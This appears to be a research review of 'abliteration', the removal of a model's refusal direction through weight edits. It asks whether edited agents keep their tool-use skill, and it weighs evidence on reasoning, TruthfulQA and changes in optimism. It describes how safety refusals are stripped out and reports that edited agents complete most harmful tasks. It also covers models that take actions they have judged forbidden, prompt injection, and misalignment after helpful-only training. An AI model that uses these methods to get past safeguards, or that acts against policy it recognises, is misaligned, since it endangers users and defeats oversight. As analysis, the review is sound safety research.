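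However, the unsafe share of calls can stay the same even when an intervention makes some calls safe. Suppose a model makes 50 calls, of which 40 are unsafe. If an intervention makes eight of the unsafe calls safe and stops the ten calls that were already safe, 32 of the remaining 40 are unsafe, so the share is still 80%. The harmful requests also offer few ways to make a safe call. For example, when a user asks for a restricted file, the natural way to use the file tool is the forbidden one.

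Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction also affects how models act. With weak steering, the unsafe share of Mistral's tool calls fell from 70% to 56%, while it called tools on benign requests as often as before. Stronger steering almost eliminated its calls. The direction may therefore affect both how the model acts and whether it acts, with the second effect dominating under stronger steering.

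For agentic skill, it matters more whether calls on *benign* requests stay correct, as we would expect if the decision were shared. Gupta and colleagues recorded only whether the model made a call on these requests. A call to the wrong tool would have counted as completing the task, so their results can't show whether the calls stayed correct.

Rodríguez and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can lose refusal while keeping some benign tool use. They removed increasing amounts of a refusal direction and tracked refusal in chat, refusal with tools and benign tool use. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusal with tools failed first, and at a lower dose than the one at which benign tool use collapsed. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove refusal and keep a working agent, although benign tool use could have degraded considerably before it collapsed.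 The result also comes from removing the direction from the residual stream, not from an attention-only edit.

Most of these experiments stop after one reply, and Gupta and colleagues never executed the tool calls. An agent that acts safely at first might act unsafely later, or the reverse. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusal rates in single replies with those in full tasks, where models called tools over many turns, and found an average difference of only 6.3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, refusing 7.5% of tasks in one reply but 31.6% over many turns. This comparison measured refusal, so it doesn't show whether changing the refusal direction would make a model lose track of a long benign task.

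### Recognising an unsafe action and taking it anyway

Some of the gap between what a model says and what it does may be unrelated to refusal. A model could recognise that an action breaks a rule without this having much effect on its behaviour.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the team that steered tool-call rates) tested whether three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters would choose actions they judged to be against policy. In each scenario, an action was possible but against the stated policy, such as sharing data with a recipient who lacked permission. In one version, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it chose its next action from a list. Gemma judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in all 60 test scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Qwen in 16.

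The relevant information was still present in the models' internal states when they chose. A probe trained on the states behind the judgements could also distinguish permitted from forbidden actions in the states behind the choices, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88. But directions that strongly changed the judgement had only 1.0–3.6% as much effect on the choice as directions derived from the choice itself, when both were applied at equal strength.

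The same separation appeared when the judgement and the choice were part of one text. The researchers pushed the model strongly towards judging "block", kept that word in the text in every condition, and then measured the model's preference for the forbidden action. The push had no clear effect beyond that of a random push. When they supplied a "block" judgement from outside, the preference shifted strongly. Text in the prompt can therefore influence the choice even when the internal state that would produce that text does not.

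This makes it less plausible that a single decision controls judging, refusing and acting. But a judgement of "block" isn't a refusal. Moving the state along r changed tool calls in Gupta and colleagues' models, so r may be more closely tied to the choice of action than an explicit safety judgement is. Chen and colleagues also scored the probabilities of actions they supplied, and a model that writes its own tool calls might behave differently.

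Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent MechSuits* that a probe could identify harmful steps by command-line agents with 97% accuracy on average, so information about harm remains readable during longer tasks too. An edit that removes refusal could leave this information in place, because a model can represent harm without acting on it.

### Shared heads and shared training

The effect of an attention-only edit depends on whether the same heads contribute to refusal in chat and with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues selected the late-layer heads and MLP neurons that contributed most to the harm signal on chat prompts relative to tool prompts, and did the same for tool prompts relative to chat prompts. They then disabled each set in turn. If the two settings rely on different components, disabling the chat set should have a larger effect than disabling the tool set on chat prompts,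 and a smaller one on tool prompts. In seven models, this was consistently true of neurons once the sets were large enough.

This wasn't true of attention heads. In 8 of 28 comparisons, disabling the heads selected for the other kind of prompt weakened the harm signal more than disabling those selected for the kind being tested. Other heads may have compensated for some of the loss, but the evidence suggests that attention supplies much the same information in both settings and that MLPs then process it differently. If so, an attention-only edit would probably affect refusal in both settings, to the extent that attention writes along the direction being removed.

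Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. In Mistral Nemo, harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 points, compared with 54.8 in Hermes 3 and only 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models still called the tool on 95–99% of benign requests.

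In the other four models, the same training damaged tool use. Benign calls fell to 81% in Llama 3.2 3B. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool on benign requests, and Qwen2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once with one recipe, so gentler training might have avoided the damage.

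## Does a model keep its reasoning and agentic skill after refusal is removed?

Models with refusal removed score about as well as before on tests of knowledge, but often do somewhat worse on hard reasoning problems. A December 2026 study of agents suggests that they can still write correct tool calls. It's much less clear whether they can finish long, harmless tasks as reliably as before, because most of the tests are short or consist of requests that the original model tends to refuse.

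### Knowledge tests

Arditi and colleagues ran their original and edited models on several standard tests. In the largest model from each of five families, the MMLU score changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by between −0.7 and +1.5. The TruthfulQA score, however, fell in all five. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse. Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the 99% confidence interval around the original model's score.

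These tests omitted the chat template, following a public leaderboard of the time, which may have made the edit look less damaging than it is. The refusal direction r was measured at template tokens, and a model may write less along r when given plain text than in a conversation, so the edit would remove less.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made a similar comparison on newer models. They removed r from the embedding, attention output and MLP output matrices of six models. As a control, they separately removed a random direction from the same matrices. Each version then answered 1,000 MMLU questions in at most four tokens each, and the first letter from A to D counted as its answer.

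| | Original score | Change in points, refusal direction removed | Change in points, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change was Qwen3-32B's fall of 2.1 points, which didn't occur with the random direction. If the two versions' scores were independent, each would have a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1000) ≈ 1.4 points at 75% accuracy on 1,000 questions. Their difference would have a standard error of 1.9, making a fall of 2.1 unremarkable. The actual comparison is more precise because both versions answered the same questions. If 150 answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is about √150 / 1000 ≈ 1.2 points.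 If only 50 did, it's 0.7, and chance becomes a poor explanation. The total scores don't show how many answers switched.

An unchanged MMLU score is also weak evidence that the rest of the model is unchanged. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the opening of a harmful reply, let the model continue it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Qwen3-14B said it had intended 42% of these replies, compared with 84% of the replies it had written without a planted opening. Removing a random direction changed these figures to 88% and 85%, nearly eliminating the difference, but lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.6 points.

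This result also complicates the use of random directions as a control. If removing r does no more damage than removing a random direction, the damage isn't specific to refusal, but it may still be large.

A model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test and still write badly. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off hidden behaviour in 16 models by steering, and they report in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

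### Reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so an edit has many more chances to cause an error. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* compared four such models before and after ablation on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by a relative 5–30%, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%.

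A single drop in AIME score means little, because the test has only 30 problems. With one attempt at each and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points. The study's error bars show one standard error either way, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The overall pattern is more convincing, because if ablation did nothing and every score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall about 2% of the time. That figure is too low, since each model supplies three scores and they aren't independent, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation.

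These drops are much larger than any in the MMLU table. Two possible reasons are the length of the answers and the direction itself. For these benchmarks, the researchers averaged activations over the whole chain of thought, then subtracted the average for prompts the model consistently answered from the average for prompts it consistently refused. A direction computed from reasoning tokens may well include something about how the model reasons. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. That's plausible, but they compared the ablated models only with the originals, so we can't rule out that removing a random direction would do similar harm.

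They also found that some chains of thought on harmful prompts hit the token limit before reaching an answer, which is damage unrelated to the model's willingness to respond.

| Share left unfinished | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ablation | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Ablating a direction from the chain of thought | 4.1% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
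| Ablating a direction from the end of the prompt | 39.9% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Some of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. The model complied in almost all the outputs it finished, so counting only refusals would have made this ablation look very effective. Gupta and colleagues guard against that mistake by judging refusal only on coherent outputs and marking any condition in which at least a quarter of the outputs were degenerate.

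How much reasoning a model loses depends heavily on the edit. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that GSM8K scores changed by +1.51 to −18.81 points across edits and models, where each score had a standard error of 1.23–1.38 points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that the average of five benchmarks changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points across 42 edited models, and that these changes did not correlate with the KL divergence at the first token of the reply.

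### Why a check on the first token can miss damage

The missing correlation matters because KL divergence at the first token is a common check for side effects. It measures how far the edited model's probabilities for the next token, Q, have moved from the original's, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

For a single token, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of any outcome differs between the two models by at most √(D/2). If D = 0.01, the probability that a one-letter answer is correct can fall by at most √0.005 ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

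The divergence D for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with each expectation taken over preceding text written by the original model. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token reply has D = 10, so the inequality limits the change in any probability to √(10/2), or about 2.2. No probability can change by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out.

The answer may still be correct, since much of the divergence may come from harmless choices such as "large" instead of "big". But a low divergence at the first token doesn't rule out severe damage after a thousand tokens, and it is usually measured on short, harmless instructions. An agent replies after a prompt full of tool descriptions and earlier results, and the two models might already differ more at the first token there.

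### Tool calls and agents

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024), an early study of agents, gave the model tools for email, web search, files and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet. The agent called one tool per step, read the result and continued until it gave a final answer. The unedited model refused all 28 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it completed 18 of them and refused 7. After the researchers removed r from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, refusals and other failures together fell from 10 to 2.

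Most of this improvement could come from the edited model attempting more tasks. The original model attempted 21 and completed 18, or 86%. At the same rate, a model that attempted all 28 would complete 24. The edited model completed 26, but two extra tasks out of 28 is too small a difference to show greater skill. Some tasks also counted as complete because the agent reported success, so a more agreeable model could score higher without doing more work. On a small set of benign tasks, the edited model did slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

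Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, tested four families of open-weight models with quite different architectures. Editing the models cut refusals on AgentHarm from 29–85% to 0–3%. The edited GPT-OSS-120B had a 73% completion rate on harmful tasks. The models largely kept their function-calling accuracy, general knowledge and knowledge of hazardous procedures.

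The function-calling result is the most direct evidence so far that a model can lose refusal and keep a large part of its agentic skill. A typical function-calling test gives the model a request and some tool descriptions, then checks whether it calls the right tool with the right arguments. It usually tests the decision to call a tool less well, because most of the requests plainly need one. In some models, the refusal direction partly controls that decision. "Largely preserved" could also include a small loss on each call, which could matter a great deal over a long task.

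The edited GPT-OSS-120B completed nearly three quarters of its harmful tasks, while a related model, GPT-OSS-20B, left 40% of its reasoning unfinished. These results don't really conflict, since the models differ in size and the researchers obtained their directions separately. But they are a reason not to generalise from one edited model to its relatives.

Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page or email. A good agent ignores the instruction and carries on with the user's task. Resistance held in three of the four families.

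Resistance to prompt injection is one of the more relevant tests for an attention edit, because the agent has to track which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and attention must carry that information forward. But resisting an injected instruction is also close to refusing a request. If an edited agent obeys a hidden instruction, it may have lost track of where the instruction came from, or it may have become more willing to obey anyone. Asking the model who gave the instruction would help distinguish the two. If it correctly names the web page as the source but still obeys, it has become more compliant without losing its ability to track context.

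### What finishing harmful tasks shows

The edited model completed 73% of the tasks, so it has kept a good deal of its skill, since a model that couldn't use tools would fail nearly all of them. Whether it lost any skill is unclear, because the original model refused too many of the tasks for a fair comparison.

Suppose the original model attempts 30 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 27, while the edited model attempts all 100 and completes 73. The score has nearly tripled, but at least two very different explanations fit these totals.

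| | Completed, of the 30 tasks both attempt | Completed, of the 70 only the edited model attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Edited model, skill intact | 27 | 46 | 73 |
| Edited model, skill damaged | 22 | 51 | 73 |

In the middle row, the edited model matches the original on the tasks they share, and its overall success per attempt is lower only because the other 70 tasks are harder. In the last row, it can no longer do five of the tasks the original could, a loss that the total alone doesn't show.

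A good comparison would use a benign version of each harmful task, with the same tools and roughly the same number of steps. The original model's score on the benign version would show how well the edited model should do on the harmful one if it had lost only refusal. This would be better than comparing the two models on just the 30 shared tasks, which are an unrepresentative sample because the original model's refusals determined which tasks were included.

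### How many tasks a comparison needs

A study also needs enough suitable tasks to detect a loss of skill. With 200 tasks per model and a success rate of about 60% for both, the standard error of each rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Even if the two models score exactly the same, the edited model's true success rate could be about 10 points lower.

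With 28 tasks, the number in Lermen and colleagues' harmful set, the interval would be about ±26 points. Their non-significant drop on a small benign set is therefore consistent with either no loss or a serious one.

Running both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise if they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. When their success rates are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Two unrelated models with 60% success would disagree on 48% of tasks, which again gives ±10 points. An edited model should disagree with its original much less often. If they disagree on 10% of 200 tasks, the interval shrinks to about ±4 points.

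Anyone claiming that skill survived should also state the largest acceptable loss, preferably before running the test, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. An interval of ±3 points requires about 430 tasks if the models' results differ on 10% of them, and about 2,050 tasks per model if their results are unrelated. "No significant difference" is a far weaker claim, because a very small study can easily produce that result even when skill has declined.

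### How small losses add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. Lowering p from 98% to 97% hardly matters for a single call, but over 20 steps it cuts the success rate from 67% to 54%.

| Steps | 98% reliable per step | 97% reliable per step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 4.5 |
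| 20 | 67% | 54% | 12.4 |
| 40 | 45% | 30% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 8.5 |

The difference is largest at about 40 steps. Beyond that it shrinks, because both agents fail at nearly everything. A benchmark that is too hard can therefore miss the damage, just as one that is too easy can.

Long tasks don't reduce the number of calls needed to detect a small loss per step. On single calls, a 95% interval of ±1 point, equal to the loss itself, takes about 1,900 calls per model. On 20-step tasks, the loss is 12.4 points, and an interval of ±12.4 points takes about 120 tasks, or 2,400 calls. If every step were an independent call with the same chance of failure, a large function-calling test would be enough to calculate the loss on long tasks.

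The better reason to run long tasks is that they test skills that single calls don't. At step 15, an agent may need a customer number from step 2, which is now thousands of tokens back. It also has to notice when a call has failed and try something else.

A difference in error recovery alone can have a large effect on how often an agent succeeds. Suppose the original and edited agents each get 2% of their calls wrong, so both score 98% on a function-calling test. If the original corrects half of its mistakes and the edited one corrects a quarter, their uncorrected error rates are 1% and 1.5%, and over 20 steps they succeed 82% and 74% of the time.

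Errors can also accumulate faster than the simple formula predicts. An agent that writes down a wrong file name at step 3 will read it back at later steps and may build the rest of the task around it. The falls on reasoning benchmarks are a reason to take this seriously, because a chain of thought is also a long sequence in which the model relies on what it wrote earlier. They don't prove that agents are affected in the same way, since a tool can return an error message that helps an agent correct its mistake, whereas a model working through a mathematics problem has to find its own mistakes.

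### Has anyone tested an attention-only edit on agent tasks?

No published study seems to have tested an attention-only edit on agent tasks. Arditi et al. and Lermen et al. edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and Nguyen et al. edited the embedding, attention and MLP matrices. Siu, Pavlovich et al. describe their edit as an established weight-level method, which usually covers more than attention.

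If function calling survives the full edit, it's probably a decent guess that it also survives the smaller, attention-only edit, but this isn't guaranteed. When attention and the MLPs write in opposite directions along r, the attention-only edit can move the stream further than the full edit does. For example, if attention writes −1 and the MLPs write +1.2, the full edit shifts the total by 0.2 and the attention-only edit shifts it by 1.0, assuming the MLPs write the same as before.

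An attention-only edit could also pass every skill test because it does very little, as in Suiche's comparison on one model, so evaluators have to report how much refusal remains.

A convincing experiment would compare the original model, the attention-only edit, the full edit, and an edit that removes a random direction from attention alone. All four would run the same few hundred benign tasks, each perhaps 20 to 40 steps long, in which later steps require details from early ones. If the attention-only edit lowered success much more than the random edit, and the failures were mostly wrong details rather than missing tool calls, that would be good evidence that removing refusal from these projections damages the agent's use of context.

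## What changes that capability benchmarks do not show?

A capability benchmark measures whether a model can find the right answer. But an agent also has to decide how much evidence is enough, whether to ask or guess, and how confident to sound, and these choices often have no single right answer. An edit could change a model's tendencies in these choices without affecting any benchmark score. Tasks where skill hardly helps are a good place to look for such changes, because a consistent difference between two models then has to come from their tendencies.

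### Stock calls with nothing to refuse

Predicting whether a share price will rise next week is close to such a task. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models and their abliterated versions the role of research director at an investment fund. Each version read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, then bet on whether the price would go up or down. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence against its own decision. The bets covered 60 Warsaw companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 5,400 calls per version and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

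| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions ("although", "despite") per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

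The 95% intervals for the extra optimism are 8.5 to 16.0 points in Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 in Qwen. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, since calls made in the same week depend on the same market news. The market's rise in 12 of the 18 weeks doesn't explain the gap, because both versions of each model received the same evidence. The edited models were also more optimistic than the originals in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

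The edited models also predicted returns no better than the originals. On the 20 largest companies, the edited Gemma gained an average of 0.57% a week when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original stayed near zero in both cases. Instruction-following barely changed. Every reply had the required format, and the clearest decline was in how often Gemma gave a concrete price or level when asked what would reverse its decision, which fell from 95% to 85%.

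After the edit, confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models. Fafuła argues that if the edit merely made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. The share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%, but if all those extra calls had dropped from 0.65 to 0.60, the average would have fallen by only 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007. The edited Gemma also acted just as decisively as before, with all five attempts at a call agreeing 91–95% of the time in every version of both models.

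### Did the loss of refusal cause the shift?

One outside publisher made both edited models and hasn't fully disclosed how, so the extra optimism could come from a crude edit rather than the loss of refusal. Two blog posts examine this objection using another of the publisher's models and a different test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. *What does abliteration actually cost?* reports that the publisher's edited Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.7 points lower than the original on MMLU, but 5.8 and 6.9 points lower on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

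In the follow-up, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, the blogger predicted that poor workmanship caused about three quarters of this loss, then tested the prediction with a more careful edit. The publisher's edit lowered the main TruthfulQA score by 7.0 points, and the careful one lowered it by 6.2. The careful edit also removed more refusal: the model refused none of 39 prompts, compared with seven after the publisher's edit. Poor workmanship therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the loss in this model. A crude edit is also a less likely explanation for Fafuła's results, although changes in a model's answers about misconceptions and in its bets on shares may have different causes.

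More seriously, Fafuła didn't test an edit along a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing a random direction can change what a model says about its own intentions while barely changing its MMLU score, and it could change optimism in the same way. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these edits changed the models' decisions, but much weaker evidence that removing refusal caused the change.

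If the refusal direction r represents danger, weakening it might well lead a model to predict better outcomes. The edit shifts what a later component reads by −(v·r)(r·x), which can have either sign, so the same kind of edit could raise confidence in one model and lower it in another. Fafuła proposes testing this by comparing the refusal direction with an optimism–caution direction inside each model.

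Fafuła's findings also differ in how much weight they can bear. Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions:

- Edited models would bet on a rise more often. They did, in both families.
- Edited models would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Hardly any version ever did so, and the 0.60 threshold was a later choice.
- Edited models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. They used fewer uncertainty words, but Fafuła fixed the list of words only after the run.

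Longer sentences could also explain the fall in uncertainty words. The rate is per 100 words, so it drops when sentences get longer, even if the model expresses just as much doubt. If Gemma's original sentences averaged 11 or 12 words, the four extra words would be enough to explain the whole fall. Qwen's rate fell much further, and length alone could explain that only if the original sentences had fewer than five words, which is hard to believe.

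It's also unclear what "optimism" means here, since the experiment used one task, one role and one language (Polish). The edited models may have become more positive or agreeable in general. Asking them whether a project will miss its deadline would help separate agreeableness from optimism, because a model that agreed would be giving the pessimistic answer.

Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that their edit left a model's chat personality unchanged. This doesn't really contradict Fafuła, because a change of 7 to 12 points in how often a model bets on a rise would be very hard to notice in conversation.

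### False findings from quantisers and chat templates

In Fafuła's earlier pilot, the edited model rarely gave low confidence because it was compressed for storage differently from the original. This difference made it seem that abliteration removes doubt.

In the pilot, the two models had gone through different quantisers, which are programs that round a model's weights so that they take up less memory. For example, an edit might change one weight from 0.37 to 0.36. If one quantiser rounds the original weight to the nearest multiple of 0.10 and another rounds the edited weight to the nearest multiple of 0.15, the results are 0.40 and 0.30. That gap is ten times as large as the edit, and nearly all of it comes from rounding.

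When Fafuła repeated the comparison with unrounded models, Gemma's low-confidence calls became more common after the edit, not rarer. In these runs, five attempts at the same call disagreed 5–9% of the time, compared with 45% in the pilot.

The second problem was in the chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. The edited Gemma came with an older template that wrapped the system prompt in brackets and printed its line breaks as code. Fafuła found this by comparing the number of tokens each version had received, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original's template. The optimism shift was larger in the repeat, so the faulty template had partly hidden the effect.

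A mistake like this could easily mislead someone testing an agent, because tool descriptions normally reach the model through the same template. An outdated template could garble them and make an edited model seem to have lost the ability to call tools. Researchers who download edited models need to check that the original and edited versions receive identical tokens. Other software differences can be harmless. The blogger tested both Qwen3.5-27B and its edited version in each of two programs, and the measured drop on TruthfulQA was 6.9 points in one and 7.0 in the other.

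### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was the only standard benchmark in Arditi and colleagues' tests on which every edited model scored lower than its original version. Scores fell by an average of 3.2 points across the 13 models, and the larger models in each family lost less.

| Family | Sizes in billions of parameters | Change in TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 |
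| Yi | 6, 34 | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | −3.4, −2.3 |

Size can't be the whole story, though, since the much newer Qwen3.5-27B lost more than any model in the table.

Other groups have found the fall too. According to *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) measured a loss of 2.7 points in a Qwen model and 4.2 in a Llama model, and Nanfack and colleagues (2026) measured 2.2 in Llama 2 13B. Wollschläger and colleagues also reproduced the fall and reduced it by about 40% with a refined refusal direction. If a different direction can remove refusal with a smaller fall, removing refusal doesn't have to cause the whole fall. This is more encouraging than the Qwen3.5-27B comparison, where a more careful choice of direction recovered very little.

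### Why might the score fall?

Arditi and colleagues' explanation is that many of the questions border on what models refuse, and one of their own examples fits this. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B denied that the government lies about this. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. The original answer pushed back against the user without refusing to help, and a tendency to push back might well depend on the same direction as refusal.

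The score might also fall for reasons unrelated to truth. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options contain patterns that let someone guess about two thirds of the answers without reading the questions, and its false answers are often familiar phrases that a model could favour because they are common. *What abliteration actually costs* tests both explanations. To remove the patterns, it compares only the best true answer with the best false one for each of 790 questions. The edited Qwen still preferred the true answer less often, 46.3% of the time, down from 49.9% before the edit. Adjusting for the length, word frequency and fluency of the answers made almost no difference.

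This post warrants some caution because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, and because it understates the largest drop in Arditi and colleagues' results. Its experiments address the right question but need to be replicated.

The post mainly claims that the edited model still has information about what is true but gives true answers less often. Its evidence is a probe that used Qwen's internal state to separate true statements from false ones, with 87.3% accuracy before the edit and 86.7% after. This shows that the information is still there, but not that the model's answers ever depended on it. Before the edit, the model preferred the true answer only half the time even though the probe scored 87%, so its answers must rely heavily on something else, which the edit could have damaged.

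The effect also varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B preferred true answers less often after the edit, while Yi 1.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B showed no clear change. Wollschläger and colleagues had found that Gemma's ordinary multiple-choice score fell by 8.3 points. The two results used different scoring, so Gemma may have become worse at spotting patterns in the options, or the two edits may have differed. The effect may vary between models because the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for truth in some of them. Measuring the cosine between the two directions in each model would be a simple first test.

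### What written answers reveal

The same post reports a much larger effect when the models wrote their own answers. An answer counted as false only if two language-model judges agreed that it asserted something false.

| Answers containing a falsehood | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

Qwen's answers went from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on 20. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model said nobody had recorded the composer's name, while the edited version confidently named the wrong person. Much of the increase in false answers came from invented details like this in otherwise correct answers.

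The post interprets the rise as a greater readiness to assert falsehoods, but a greater readiness to assert anything, true or false, would have much the same effect. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims contains at least one falsehood 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time, and an answer with seven claims 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% of the time. A model could therefore go from Qwen's first figure to its second by making more claims, each as reliable as before. Fafuła's edited models also wrote more, so this is worth checking. Making more claims can't explain why Qwen preferred true answers less often when choosing between only two, but that change was less than a third as large.

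An agent that readily fills gaps may invent a missing customer number instead of asking for it or looking it up. The resulting tool call would be well formed, but it would either fail or, more seriously, succeed on the wrong account. A function-calling test that supplies every value in the request would not reveal this problem.

Written answers can also reveal a loss of ability, as Harabor and colleagues found with steering. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that one edited model lost 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, but 53 points on a coding test, where one bad line can stop a program from running.

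### Removing refusal by training

Developers can also remove refusal by fine-tuning a model to be "helpful-only", meaning that it follows instructions whether or not they are harmful. A model trained on examples of helping with harmful requests might learn a broader lesson, such as to care less about harm. A direct edit doesn't train the model on examples of how to behave, so if both methods caused the same changes, the loss of refusal, or of something closely tied to it, would be a more likely cause.

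Helpful-only training seems to worsen behaviour well beyond refusal. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger found this in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, according to *What abliteration actually costs*. OpenAI's researchers had seen signs of it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7%, which is roughly the share of its answers that showed harmful values or intentions. They attribute the misalignment to the helpful-only training, and it was confined to a few narrow areas.

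These results resemble the edited models' optimism and false answers only in a general way. Misalignment, bets on shares and beliefs about UFOs are very different, and a model could change on one without changing on the others. A proper comparison would take two copies of the same model, remove refusal from one by editing and from the other by training, and give both the same tests.

Arditi and colleagues made a small comparison of directional ablation and fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B, though it measured the general change in the model's text rather than changes in its tendencies. The original model wrote answers to harmless instructions, and they checked how much less probable those answers became after each method removed refusal. The average loss per token, which rises as text becomes less probable, increased by 0.018 after directional ablation and by 0.078 after fine-tuning, so ablation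 changed the model's ordinary answers much less. Some of the difference may be stylistic, because the fine-tuning used answers written by another model.

Further training can also enlarge a side effect that starts out small. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, or on artificial examples of a model gaming its tests, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original level. They don't know whether this happens in other models. Abliterated models would be worth testing for it, since someone who wants an agent without refusals may well edit a model before training it to use tools.

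## Is the refusal direction a clean thing to remove?

The refusal direction r is estimated as a difference between two averages, so it contains everything that differs on average between the harmful and harmless prompts, including differences unrelated to refusal. The method also assumes that refusal is one thing with one direction. If the estimate or the assumption is wrong, removing r could damage an agent even if refusal and tool use are entirely separate in the model.

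### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because fulfilling it would be dangerous, or because the user hasn't specified which file they mean. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The other four were refusals of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

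In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The median across all pairs was 0.57, and the similarity between general safety and incomplete requests was only 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had similarities of 0.95 or more.

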